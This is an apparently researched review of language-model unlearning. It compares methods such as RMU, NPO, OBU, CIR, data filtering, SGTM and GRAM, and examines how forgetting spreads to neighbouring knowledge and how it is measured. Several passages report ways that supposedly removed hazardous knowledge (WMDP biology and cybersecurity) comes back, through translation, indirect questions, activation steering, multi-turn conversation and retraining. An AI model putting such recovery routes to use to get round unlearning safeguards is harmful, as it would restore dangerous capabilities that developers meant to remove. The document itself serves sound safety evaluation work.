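In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a model the TOFU facts in one language, then trained it to forget them in the same language or another. For the forgetting step, they used DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B when they asked questions in the language used to teach the facts. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure whether an answer means the same as the correct one.

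| Taught in | Score before unlearning | Change after unlearning in the same language | Change after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −90 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 |

Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish. Unlearning in those languages affected English much less, lowering the score on English facts by 17 points for German and 16 for Turkish. This partly contrasts with the Russian example from Aya, where English was more easily affected than Russian. The studies used different models, methods and languages, and Aya had learned each fact ten times over, so they don't show which direction is generally stronger.

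The pattern here follows the alphabet better than the language family, since Turkish is unrelated to English but shares its script, while Russian is related to English but uses a different script. This is possibly because an author's name usually looks the same in English, German and Turkish, so the model may have learned to say "I don't know" whenever that name appears. This is conjecture, and the strong link between English and Korean in Aya shows that languages don't need a shared script to be linked.

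Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning had mainly changed the models' later layers. It had left the early and middle layers, where the models handle different languages in a shared way, largely intact. By adjusting activations while the models ran, they recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. Shone and Dunlap found similar suppression in the later layers of models that had unlearned cybersecurity.

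### Stereotypes carried over further

Farashah and colleagues ran a second experiment on stereotypes about nationalities. One multiple-choice question describes a person as "wealthy" and asks who the person is. The options are four places or nationalities and "Unknown". Training penalised the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown". After unlearning in English with either of the two reported methods, the model chose stereotyped answers much less often in all ten languages.

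This fits the hypothesis that forgetting a behaviour spreads further than forgetting a fact, but the two experiments differ in more than their targets. In the stereotype experiment, one replacement answer suited every question, so the model could succeed by choosing "Unknown" more often. The researchers had to add a penalty for drifting from the original model, because without it the model gave neutral replies to unrelated questions too. The test also can't show whether the stereotype would reappear in a story or a hiring recommendation. The original model's bias also varied by language, so the size of the effect is hard to compare between languages.

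### Questions that leave out the name

The simplest way to vary a question within one language is to describe the target instead of naming it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 400 TOFU questions about authors the model was meant to forget. One direct question asks for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, and an indirect version asks what career "the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" pursues. GPT-4o wrote five indirect versions of each question and judged whether the answers revealed the target fact.

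The table shows the percentage of answers that did. The last column shows how closely the model's answers about the other authors match the correct ones, on a scale with a maximum of 1. ECO is the method that scrambles a question if a classifier flags it.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions | Authors to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.3% | 15.6% | 0.995 |
| RMU | 4.0% | 14.6% | 0.991 |
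| ECO | 12.8% | 13.9% | 0.980 |
| NPO | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.486 |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.540 |
| DPO | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.542 |
| CURE | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.995 |

After RMU, the model gave almost none of its earlier direct answers but still gave nearly all of the indirect ones. It revealed the target on 291 of 2,000 indirect questions, compared with 312 for the original model.

The indirect figures look low because the questions are vague. There may be many Taiwanese authors who write about leadership, and even the original model usually failed to identify the right one. The useful comparison for RMU's 14.6% is a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, which gave the target fact on 3.6% of indirect questions by inference or luck. The original model scored about 12 points higher than that, and RMU removed only about 1 of those points. A developer who saw only the 14.6% might wrongly think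 that the method had worked.

Compared with a model retrained without TOFU's invented authors, RMU suppressed too much on direct questions and too little on indirect ones. On direct questions, RMU gave the target fact 4.0% of the time, while the retrained model gave it 23.8% of the time. The retrained model could guess some facts because the invented biographies follow predictable patterns, such as an author from Baku drawing inspiration from the city's rich culture.

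NPO, GradDiff and DPO suppressed indirect answers, but the models also lost about half their score on the authors they were supposed to remember. Kim and colleagues ran these methods with default settings, so better tuning might reduce the trade-off.

They also found that answers became less plausible. They define plausibility as the probability per token that the model without the forgotten authors gives to an answer's first 15 tokens. That model's own answers to direct questions scored 0.86, while NPO's scored 0.05 and RMU's 0.0001. RMU's reply to the question about the father's profession was a string of broken phrases and numbers, so any user would notice that something was wrong.

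A low plausibility score doesn't always mean the output is gibberish. The original model scored only 0.12 because its answers were correct, and the reference model, which never learned the facts, assigns them low probability. A clear refusal would also score badly if the reference model never refuses, which may explain DPO's 0.01.

CURE, Kim and colleagues' method, doesn't change the original model's weights. The model drafts an answer, a search finds the most relevant entries in a list of forbidden facts, and a small added module rewrites the draft if it reveals one of them. CURE handles indirect wording better because it checks the answer instead of the question. But it only hides the facts from users, and the model still contains them. Kim and colleagues also trained the module partly on indirect TOFU questions about other authors, which probably helped it on this test.

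*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also tested indirect questions, on five unlearning methods including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. It reports that in most of the models, forgotten facts came back more often on questions that take several steps of reasoning than on single-step ones.

### Which facts survive?

Some facts may be harder to remove because they connect to many others. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025, revised in 2026) studies this using one graph for Harry Potter and another for US senators from 2000 to 2010. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 nodes, which are characters, places, objects and events, and two nodes are linked if they appear in the same chapter. The senators graph has 1,550 nodes, with links based on joint mentions in Wikipedia articles.

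They then scored each prompt by the entities it names:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here freq(n) is how often prompt x names entity n, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest of the domain's most prominent figures. A prompt that names Harry and a minor character two links away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.7. The score rises when a prompt names more people or people closer to the centre of the graph.

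The tests covered four open models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and two unlearning methods. WHP, first used to make a model forget Harry Potter, trains the model to continue the forget-set text with generic words. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set. Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores drew more factual answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. WHP weakened this correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. GA+KL reversed it, to between −0.14 and −0.25, so prompts about better-connected material now tended to draw fewer factual answers.

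Shah and colleagues think that WHP overrides the answer but leaves the route to it intact. They also think that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so each GA+KL training step damages those weights again. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that no fact is hard to forget under every method.

To test for causation, they rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities. With WHP, raising the scores of low-scoring prompts increased factual recall from 11% to 69%. With GA+KL, the same change lowered recall from 13% to 4%, and lowering the scores of high-scoring prompts raised it from 37% to 62%. These changes go in the directions their theory predicts. But before any rewriting, recall under GA+KL was higher for high-scoring prompts (37%) than for low-scoring ones (13%), which doesn't fit their theory or the negative correlation they report.

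One of the rewrites also replaced "the bill" with the full name of a 2003 Medicare law and mentioned three senators, which gives the model extra clues. Under the printed instructions, the judging models assess what share of a response is verifiable. Those instructions don't include the correct answer, so a true but irrelevant sentence could count as recall.

Shah and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict which prompts would still draw a factual answer. It used the graph measures, the unlearning method, the size of the language model, the domain and the wording style. On new prompts from the same two domains, it was right 75.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 64% when they trained it on Harry Potter and tested it on senators, and to 59% when they did the reverse.

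They describe this as well above chance, but the 50% baseline is easy to beat. After unlearning, average recall was only 13% to 31%, so a rule that always predicted "forgotten" would do well on the unlearned models. On a fairer measure, the predictor ranked a recalled prompt above a forgotten one 69% of the time for senators and 65% for Harry Potter, compared with 50% by chance. The graph may have contributed little even to these results, because the data included the original models and the predictor's inputs showed which models had gone through unlearning. A developer could use the predictor as a rough guide to which facts to check first, but not to decide which ones to leave unchecked.

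### Exam formats

The format of a question can change how much forgetting a test finds, even when the fact is the same. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports strong forgetting on the questions used in training and much less on rewordings of them. Models made more errors about the forgotten claims on true/false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. On claims they should have kept, the damage was greatest on fill-in-the-blank questions. A developer who tested only with fill-in-the-blank questions would therefore see less forgetting and more spillover than one who used true/false questions. The raw error rates aren't fully comparable, though, because a guess is right half the time on a true/false question and almost never on a blank.

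Two models with similar multiple-choice scores can also differ in how much information they retain. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP's biology questions. It scored 25% after gradient ascent and 27% after RMU, both close to chance. When a first answer was wrong, the model had to choose again from the other three options. The gradient ascent version then chose correctly 68% of the time and the RMU version 37%, where guessing would give 33%. Gradient ascent had stopped the model from choosing the right answer first but left much of the information intact. The RMU version's result is closer to real forgetting, but Pan and Wang suspect that this version had become rigid, because it rarely changed its answers after feedback.

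The scoring method also matters, and neither comparing the full text of the answer options nor comparing only the letters A to D is always more sensitive. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing the full text can reveal knowledge that comparing letters misses. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes an opposite case, in which further training returned accuracy to its original level when the software compared letters, but not when it compared the full text.

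Some evidence suggests that unlearned models don't keep hidden knowledge of the subject. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that read both images and text by reordering the answer options in forgotten questions. In the main experiments, the unlearned models answered the reordered questions correctly about as often as a model retrained without the forgotten data. In one setting, 13% of the forgotten questions seemed to come back in the unlearned models, but so did 26% in the retrained one. Without that comparison, the 13% would have looked like surviving knowledge. Reordering the options is a mild change, however, so the results are weak evidence about translations or indirect questions.

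### Conversations and coding tasks

Pan and Wang also tested whether an earlier conversation changes what a model reveals. A simulated user asked the model several questions and gave feedback on each answer before the model received a final multiple-choice question from WMDP. The earlier questions were about either the forgotten subject or sociology, and were either multiple choice or open-ended.

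With gradient ascent and NPO, models often answered the final question more accurately when a conversation came before it. Llama improved even after open-ended questions about sociology, which shared neither the topic nor the format of the final question. For Zephyr-7B, a shared format had the largest effect, and a shared topic added to it. This again suggests that the model's response depends partly on the form of the text. With RMU, earlier questions about the forgotten subject could damage the rest of the conversation. Incomplete forgetting and spillover can therefore both depend on what a user said several turns before.

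The final question was still an exam question, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would reveal in an ordinary discussion. None of the studies described here tests for the target with a coding task. Researchers could do this safely with invented authors, for example by asking for a program that stores each author's birthplace and prizes in a table. If forgetting depends on the form of the request, a model that fails the exam might still fill in the table correctly.

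Persistent questioning and later training can also bring back supposedly forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger (2024) studied the effect of later training. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which changed questions and strategic prompts showed that forgetting was less durable than it appeared.

### How much a low score proves

A model that scores 25% on WMDP fails an English multiple-choice exam under one scoring method. This has some practical value, since the model is probably also less helpful to someone who asks plain, direct questions. But the score doesn't show that the model has lost the subject, because the knowledge may only be suppressed, or the model may no longer give usable answers. Kim and colleagues found unusable answers when they had Zephyr-7B write out its chosen option after RMU. It got only 1.9% of the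 biology questions right, far below chance, because just 7.5% of its replies matched any of the options.

If a model fails in one format but succeeds in another, the success is more informative. A model that answers correctly in Hindi, or from a description, more often than one that never learned the facts still has some of the knowledge. Failure in many formats makes real forgetting more likely but can't prove it, because the model might succeed in a format that wasn't tested.

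*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests each fact with three questions, each in 15 versions, and counts the fact as forgotten only if none of the 45 answers reveals it. For a fact about the *Challenger* disaster, the questions are when the shuttle broke apart, which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and how long into its flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. This rule needs a baseline, because a model that knew nothing would still appear to remember about 60% of the facts if it had an independent 2% chance of a lucky answer each time (1 − 0.98⁴⁵).

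Most of these language experiments make models of up to 13 billion parameters forget invented authors, fictional characters or public figures. They don't measure how much hazardous biology a model can still recall when asked in another language, or how much a much larger model could infer from the facts that remain.

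## Can the forgetting be confined to its subject?

Developers can try to limit spillover after training, by restricting how they edit the finished model, or during training, by stopping the subject from spreading through the model's weights. The usual precaution after training is a well-chosen retain set. Chang and Lee protected similarly worded questions by adding such questions to the retain set, and Mushtaq and colleagues recovered some lost refusals in the same way. But a retain set does little for abilities unlike those it covers, and nobody can list every ability worth keeping. Two newer methods restrict the edit itself.

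### Shielding harmless questions from the edit

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses pairs of requests to decide what to protect. Each pair joins a hazardous request to a harmless one from the same field, such as exploiting a software flaw and checking that a patch has fixed it. The method, OBU for short, has four steps:

1. Run the harmless requests through the model and record the activations that enter certain layers. Ronchetti used 2,076 requests and the output stage of attention in the last quarter of the layers.
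2. Find the directions in which these activations are largest, and keep just enough of them to cover 95% of the activations' total squared length.
3. Build a projector, a matrix that deletes those directions from any activation. If the columns of V are the kept directions, the projector is $P = I - VV^{\top}$.
4. Change the layer's weights in such a way that the change acts only on what the projector lets through.

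The original layer turns an activation h into Wh, and the edited layer turns it into

$$Wh + \Delta W\,P\,h$$

Suppose each activation has two entries, and harmless security questions give (1, 0) while hazardous ones give (0.8, 0.6). The projector sets the first entry to zero. For a harmless question nothing is left, so the layer's output stays the same whatever ΔW is. For a hazardous one, the edit can still act on the remaining 0.6.

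OBU comes in two versions. Projected LoRA trains ΔW by gradient ascent on WMDP's cybersecurity text, with a loss that levels off instead of falling without limit. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Closed-Form Weight Surgery, which needs no training, finds the main directions of the activations on hacking text and subtracts the layer's response to them. As in Projected LoRA, the change is applied only after it passes through the projector.

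The mathematical guarantee is only approximate, because up to 5% of the harmless activations' squared length still gets through the projector, and a large ΔW could amplify it. The guarantee also covers only activations that resemble those of the harmless requests. In the example, the edit would apply in full to a Python question with an activation of (0, 1).

Ronchetti tested OBU on four open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows results for Projected LoRA as percentages. The first column, calculated from the reported scores, gives the share of 519 unseen hazardous requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

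| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Three of the models lost almost none of the knowledge that WMDP measures. Qwen became much more likely to refuse, which Ronchetti attributes to its existing tendency to refuse. SmolLM, which almost never refused before, didn't change.

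Granite's forgetting was not selective: it lost 77% of its above-chance score on WMDP and 73% of its above-chance score on MMLU. Ronchetti notes that the MMLU score fell in every setting where the WMDP score fell substantially. Protecting more directions (enough to cover 99%) raised Granite's MMLU score to 43.3%, but it also raised the WMDP score to 33.3%.

After Projected LoRA, every model complied with at least 99.8% of the requests in the harmless halves of the pairs, but the original models already complied with at least 99.6%. Compliance also doesn't show that the answers were right, since a model that had forgotten how to check a patch could still comply and get it wrong. For Qwen, Ronchetti also reports no loss of compliance in a control without the projector, although that figure may describe only a later retraining stage. The scores are therefore little evidence that the projector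 protected the neighbouring domain.

Outside cybersecurity, the only test was overall MMLU accuracy. Ronchetti didn't run a coding or chat test, or compare OBU with RMU or NPO.

### Removing what the facts have in common

Sondej and Yang observe that most of what happens inside a model when it recalls a fact isn't specific to that fact. By comparing weight updates, they estimate that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" would disrupt "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

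Their method, CIR, works on the two ingredients of each weight update. For one token, the update to a layer is the product of the activation entering the layer, a, and the gradient arriving at its output, g:

$$\Delta W \propto g\,a^{\top}$$

CIR removes the common part of both before multiplying them. It first runs the forget set through the model and stores all the activations and gradients. It then finds their average and their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most. For activations, it computes

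$$a' = a - (a\cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot c_i)\,c_i$$

where m is the direction of the average and the $c_i$ are the principal components. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and recalculated them after each pass through the forget set.

Suppose the activation is (5, 1, 0) for the Paris sentence and (5, 0, 1) for the Madrid sentence, where the 5 represents "capital of a country". Their dot product is 25, so an update built from one will strongly affect the other. CIR removes the shared first entry, which reduces the dot product to zero.

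OBU needs examples of what to protect, whereas CIR treats anything common across the forget set as too general to be the target. But if the forget set contains only virology, the common part may include virology itself. CIR might then erase particular facts about viruses and leave the model's general knowledge of the subject intact. This is conjecture, but it would help preserve neighbouring domains at the expense of removing the whole subject.

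The experiments fit that reading in one respect, because they targeted individual facts. Sondej and Yang selected 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, turned each into three simple sentences, and used these as the forget set for Llama-3.1-8B. Their retain sets were general web text on biology and on computing, which is much closer to the target than RMU's Wikipedia articles. They stopped unlearning as soon as the loss on WikiText rose by 0.1%, then retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested whether its knowledge of the other 20% came back.

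After this retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best rival method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity, even though the rivals were allowed to raise the WikiText loss by 3%. The ratio of 80 is partly due to how little the best rival lowered accuracy in biology. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so that rival can't have lowered it by more than 1.25 points.

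CIR was tested outside both target fields, on WikiText, but an average over an encyclopaedia can hide damage to one subject, as an MMLU average can. If one token in 500 concerned viruses and those tokens had an average loss, a 50% rise in their loss would raise the overall loss by only 0.1%. WikiText loss is also weak evidence of how well a model writes code or holds a conversation. To find out how CIR affects harmless subjects close to the target fields, researchers would have to test the edited model on questions about those subjects.

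Sondej and Yang also linked spillover to shallow forgetting. Forgetting that happened before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% mostly survived retraining, while later forgetting usually didn't. They think a damaging edit breaks general concepts that also appear in the attacker's retraining text, so retraining quickly repairs those concepts and brings the facts back. If so, damage to other abilities is a sign that the forgetting won't last. Shone and Dunlap suspect nearly the opposite, that erasing knowledge would do more collateral damage than hiding it. Both could be right if isolated facts are easier to remove without other damage than whole subjects are.

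### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A developer who controls pretraining can remove the unwanted text before the model reads it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried this at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a small language model to recognise harmful documents, scored the pretraining collection with it, and discarded everything above a chosen threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered collection and one on an equal number of unfiltered documents.

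At the selected threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed 33% of the above-chance score.

They checked five harmless abilities: MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, MMLU as a whole, maths, code and prose. None fell significantly at that threshold. With stricter filtering, chemistry and biology declined most, as one would expect if damage fades with distance from the filtered subject. The maths results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. They measured perplexity for code and prose, so the code result shows that the filtered model predicts programs as well as before, but doesn't show whether the programs it writes still run.

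Scores on harmless questions may have held steady partly because the filter removed so little hazardous knowledge. If the damage followed the same pattern as RMU's on Zephyr, removing only 33% of the above-chance WMDP score would come with losses of about 28% on boundary questions, 2% on high-school and college subjects in the same field, and 1% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues didn't use boundary questions, and their science and MMLU tests could easily miss losses of 1% or 2%.

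O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed more training text in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from WMDP's biology forget set. The "strong" filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training, but for the last 50 billion tokens it discarded those documents only if a trained classifier also flagged them.

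The table shows accuracy in per cent. The multiple-choice row leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the row below it, the software gives the model each option separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
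| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

Both filters lowered scores on the harder version of WMDP to about chance, and removed 42% to 50% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice version. General scores changed little, apart from a 1.7-point drop on MMLU with the strong filter and a 7-point rise on LAMBADA with the weak one. There is no obvious reason why training on less virology would make a model better at predicting last words, so the LAMBADA rise suggests that two training runs can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the filter.

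Some of the 1.7-point drop in the overall MMLU score must come from subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues treat four of the 57 subjects as biology, and these make up about 5% of the questions. To cause the whole drop, scores on those four would have to fall by about 33 points, to well below what random guessing would score. The other 53 subjects include anatomy, nutrition and clinical knowledge, so part of the drop may be damage to the model's medical knowledge, or it may be random variation.

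They also scored high-school and college biology separately. They describe the effects on general abilities as minor, but their claim of no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology.

Filtering may work better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models less resistant to certain attacks. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so there is nothing equally specific to remove.

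### What else the filter removes

A filter that recognises hazardous virology by its vocabulary will also discard harmless text that uses the same words. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", "immunosuppressive therapies", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

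The share was probably much lower in the real training data. The blocklist flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main collection. In a separate run, O'Brien and colleagues kept any flagged document that a classifier rated less than 50% likely to be a target, and removed only 0.94% of the collection. The classifier therefore rated nearly nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter discarded as more likely harmless than not.

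This objection describes the filters correctly, but the measured harm is small. One reason may be that large collections repeat much of their information. A model that misses one page about memory cells can learn about them from another page with fewer technical terms. With the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues also replaced discarded documents with scientific ones that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science in the training data about the same.

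Another possible reason is that the tests are too easy. School biology appears in thousands of documents that no blocklist would remove, so a filtered model can score well on it and still do badly on questions about immunosuppressive drugs. Harmless specialist knowledge is most likely to be lost when it is closely related to the target subject and rare in the training data. Neither MMLU nor the other general tests measure such knowledge well.

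A better classifier should reduce the harm, but it's hard to tell which classifier is better. Chen and colleagues found that a large model given written instructions did best at sorting artificial test documents. But when they used it to check the small classifier's decisions on real data, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model with no filter.

Developers can also filter at the token level, removing individual words or passages from training instead of whole documents. For example, a developer could train a model on an article about vaccine design but exclude the two paragraphs on how to make a virus more transmissible from the training signal. In principle, this keeps the harmless text around a hazardous passage. Developers would still have to decide what to do with sentences that are useful for both harmless and harmful purposes, and they would need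 to label every passage instead of every document.

### Storing the subject in removable parts

Mislabeled documents are a problem for any filter, because the whole model trains on any hazardous text that slips through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on the hazardous text but tries to control where in the model the resulting knowledge is stored. Its method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), builds on an earlier technique called gradient routing.

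SGTM reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. What happens next depends on the label of the text:

- On text labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parts learn from it.
- On text labelled as safe, the reserved parts are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On text with no clear label, the whole model trains in the normal way.

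At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Text labelled as the unwanted subject never changes the weights that other abilities use, so those weights don't need correcting later.

Once the reserved parts of the model have started to specialise in a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those parts, even if it is unlabelled. In experiments with models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger models stored less of what they learned from this unlabelled text in their general weights.

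In the most relevant test for neighbouring domains, Shilov and colleagues aimed to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of performance on those three fields, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. The same was true at any given level of general performance.

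This result makes sense because the weak filter leaves in medical articles that explain a good deal of biology, while the strict filter removes the medical articles along with the biology. With SGTM, the model can train on those articles while much of their biology collects in the reserved parts.

SGTM needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. In another experiment, which aimed to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, the SGTM model predicted English slightly worse than a filtered model did. All these results measure how well a tiny model predicts text, so they can't show whether it would still answer a question about a medicine correctly.

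Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_{\text{core}}$ is the ordinary network block, $E_i$ is the module for subject i, and the switch $m_i$ is 1 or 0. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A vetted virology laboratory could use a version with the virology module on, and the public could use one with it off. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls a filter a "blunt instrument" by comparison, because each combination of subjects requires its own training run.

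When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module run together, and the module always learns. Anthropic describes the core as temporarily frozen during this step, but in the main experiment it still learned from about half of the batches on the four subjects. The developer chooses this share, and a higher one improves the model's knowledge of virology when the module is on but leaves more of that knowledge in place when the module is off. On general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

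Roland and colleagues measure the results by compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted a type of text as well as the model being tested, and divide the training up to that point by the total. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the tested model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The difference in loss can be small, because progress slows as training goes on. If loss fell in proportion to training steps to the power −0.1, a ratio of 0.6 would mean a loss only 5% higher than the ordinary model's at the end of training.

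In a small test with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On stories about deadlines, one of the forgotten themes, they scored 0.61 and 0.65 respectively. Even a model trained without any stories on that theme could still partly predict them, because it had learned ordinary English from the other stories.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the removable subjects. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM and filtering were about equally good at keeping general ability and chosen subjects while removing the others. When only half of the training text had labels, GRAM removed the subjects much better, with a ratio of 0.60 compared with 0.85 for filtering.

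A simpler alternative is to train a model on general text only, then train a small LoRA add-on for each subject. In tests, this matched GRAM on most measures, including at larger sizes, but did worse when several add-ons were on at once and when labels were missing. A developer with good labels who needs only one subject at a time might therefore get much the same benefit without changing how pretraining works.

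As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the difference between kept and removed subjects widened with both GRAM and filtering. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject and so have more to lose. They trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes.

None of these tests separately measures a harmless subject close to the forgotten one. The general score averages over educational web pages, scientific papers and code, so a loss in immunology would barely change it. The Lisp experiment comes closest to a test of coding, because the core had learned other programming languages, but Roland and colleagues measured prediction there too and didn't run any programs.

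The researchers acknowledge several limits. Nobody has tested GRAM on a model as large as the strongest current ones or in a company's full training process, and Anthropic hasn't applied it to any of its commercial models. Next-token prediction is only a stand-in for real tasks. Later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, might also weaken the separation.

### What a model that never saw the subject can show

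Unlearning researchers usually lack a model that never learned the subject to compare against. Filtered models, which are trained on data with the subject removed, come close. If a filtered model also does worse on vaccines, a loss of that size in an unlearned model looks unavoidable.

A filtered model that lacks the subject but keeps neighbouring knowledge shows that forgetting one doesn't require losing the other. If a model loses both, the wider loss may still have been avoidable, because the filter may have removed harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered out hazardous biology, the strongly filtered model lost 1.7 points on MMLU. The weakly filtered model lost only 0.1 points, even though it did slightly worse on the multiple-choice version of WMDP, so most of the 1.7-point loss can't have been necessary for that much forgetting.

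A filtered model can also make the unavoidable loss look too small. If hazardous documents get past the filter, the model learns some of what they contain, and some of its knowledge of the neighbouring field may depend on them. Filtered models in both Anthropic's study and *Deep Ignorance* still scored above chance on multiple-choice WMDP questions, so they don't show how much knowledge of the neighbouring field a model would lose if it were completely ignorant of the hazardous subject.

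Even an imperfect reference is useful when it shares its design and most of its training data with the unlearned model. O'Brien and colleagues made such a comparison by applying circuit breaking, which uses the representation rerouting described earlier, to their unfiltered model. Circuit breaking and filtering had similarly minor effects on the general tests. Circuit breaking lowered the score on multiple-choice WMDP slightly more, while filtering lowered the score on the harder version slightly more. On these benchmarks, filtering didn't clearly preserve other abilities better than a good edit after training.

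Filtering's clearer advantage is that the forgetting lasts. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, whereas circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia text. Smaller experiments gave similar results. SGTM's model needed 92 million tokens of retraining to recover its biology knowledge, compared with 13 million after RMU. Roland and colleagues found that retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

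The two approaches also cause different kinds of damage. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models questions about hazardous biology along with an abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, but those with circuit breaking often failed to use the abstract. A filtered model's ability to use supplied text is a safety weakness, because an attacker can provide the missing paper, but it also lets a vaccine researcher fill a gap in the model's knowledge by pasting in a paper. An edit that scrambles the model's processing of virology could interfere with that too.

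Some loss may remain with any method. Roland and colleagues concede that where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, a clean separation may be impossible. GRAM illustrates the difficulty because the developer must label every batch of text. If the developer labels an article on how viruses enter cells as virology, the model's answers about vaccines may get worse when the virology module is off. Labeling the article as general text instead keeps the knowledge in the core, where anyone can use it.

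## What test would show how far the forgetting spreads?

None of the studies described so far tested the same unlearned model on all four of these: the forgotten subject, harmless questions about related topics, code and conversation. Researchers who tested conversation usually left out code, and none of them ran programs the model had written. A better test would cover all four areas for several forgotten subjects, with enough questions to distinguish damage from chance variation.

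### A grid of subjects

A commenter in an online discussion of unlearning benchmarks proposed a test that uses several textbooks and an exam on each one's subject. The tester would make a fresh copy of the model forget each textbook, then give every copy all the exams. The results would form a grid with one row per forgotten subject and one column per tested subject.

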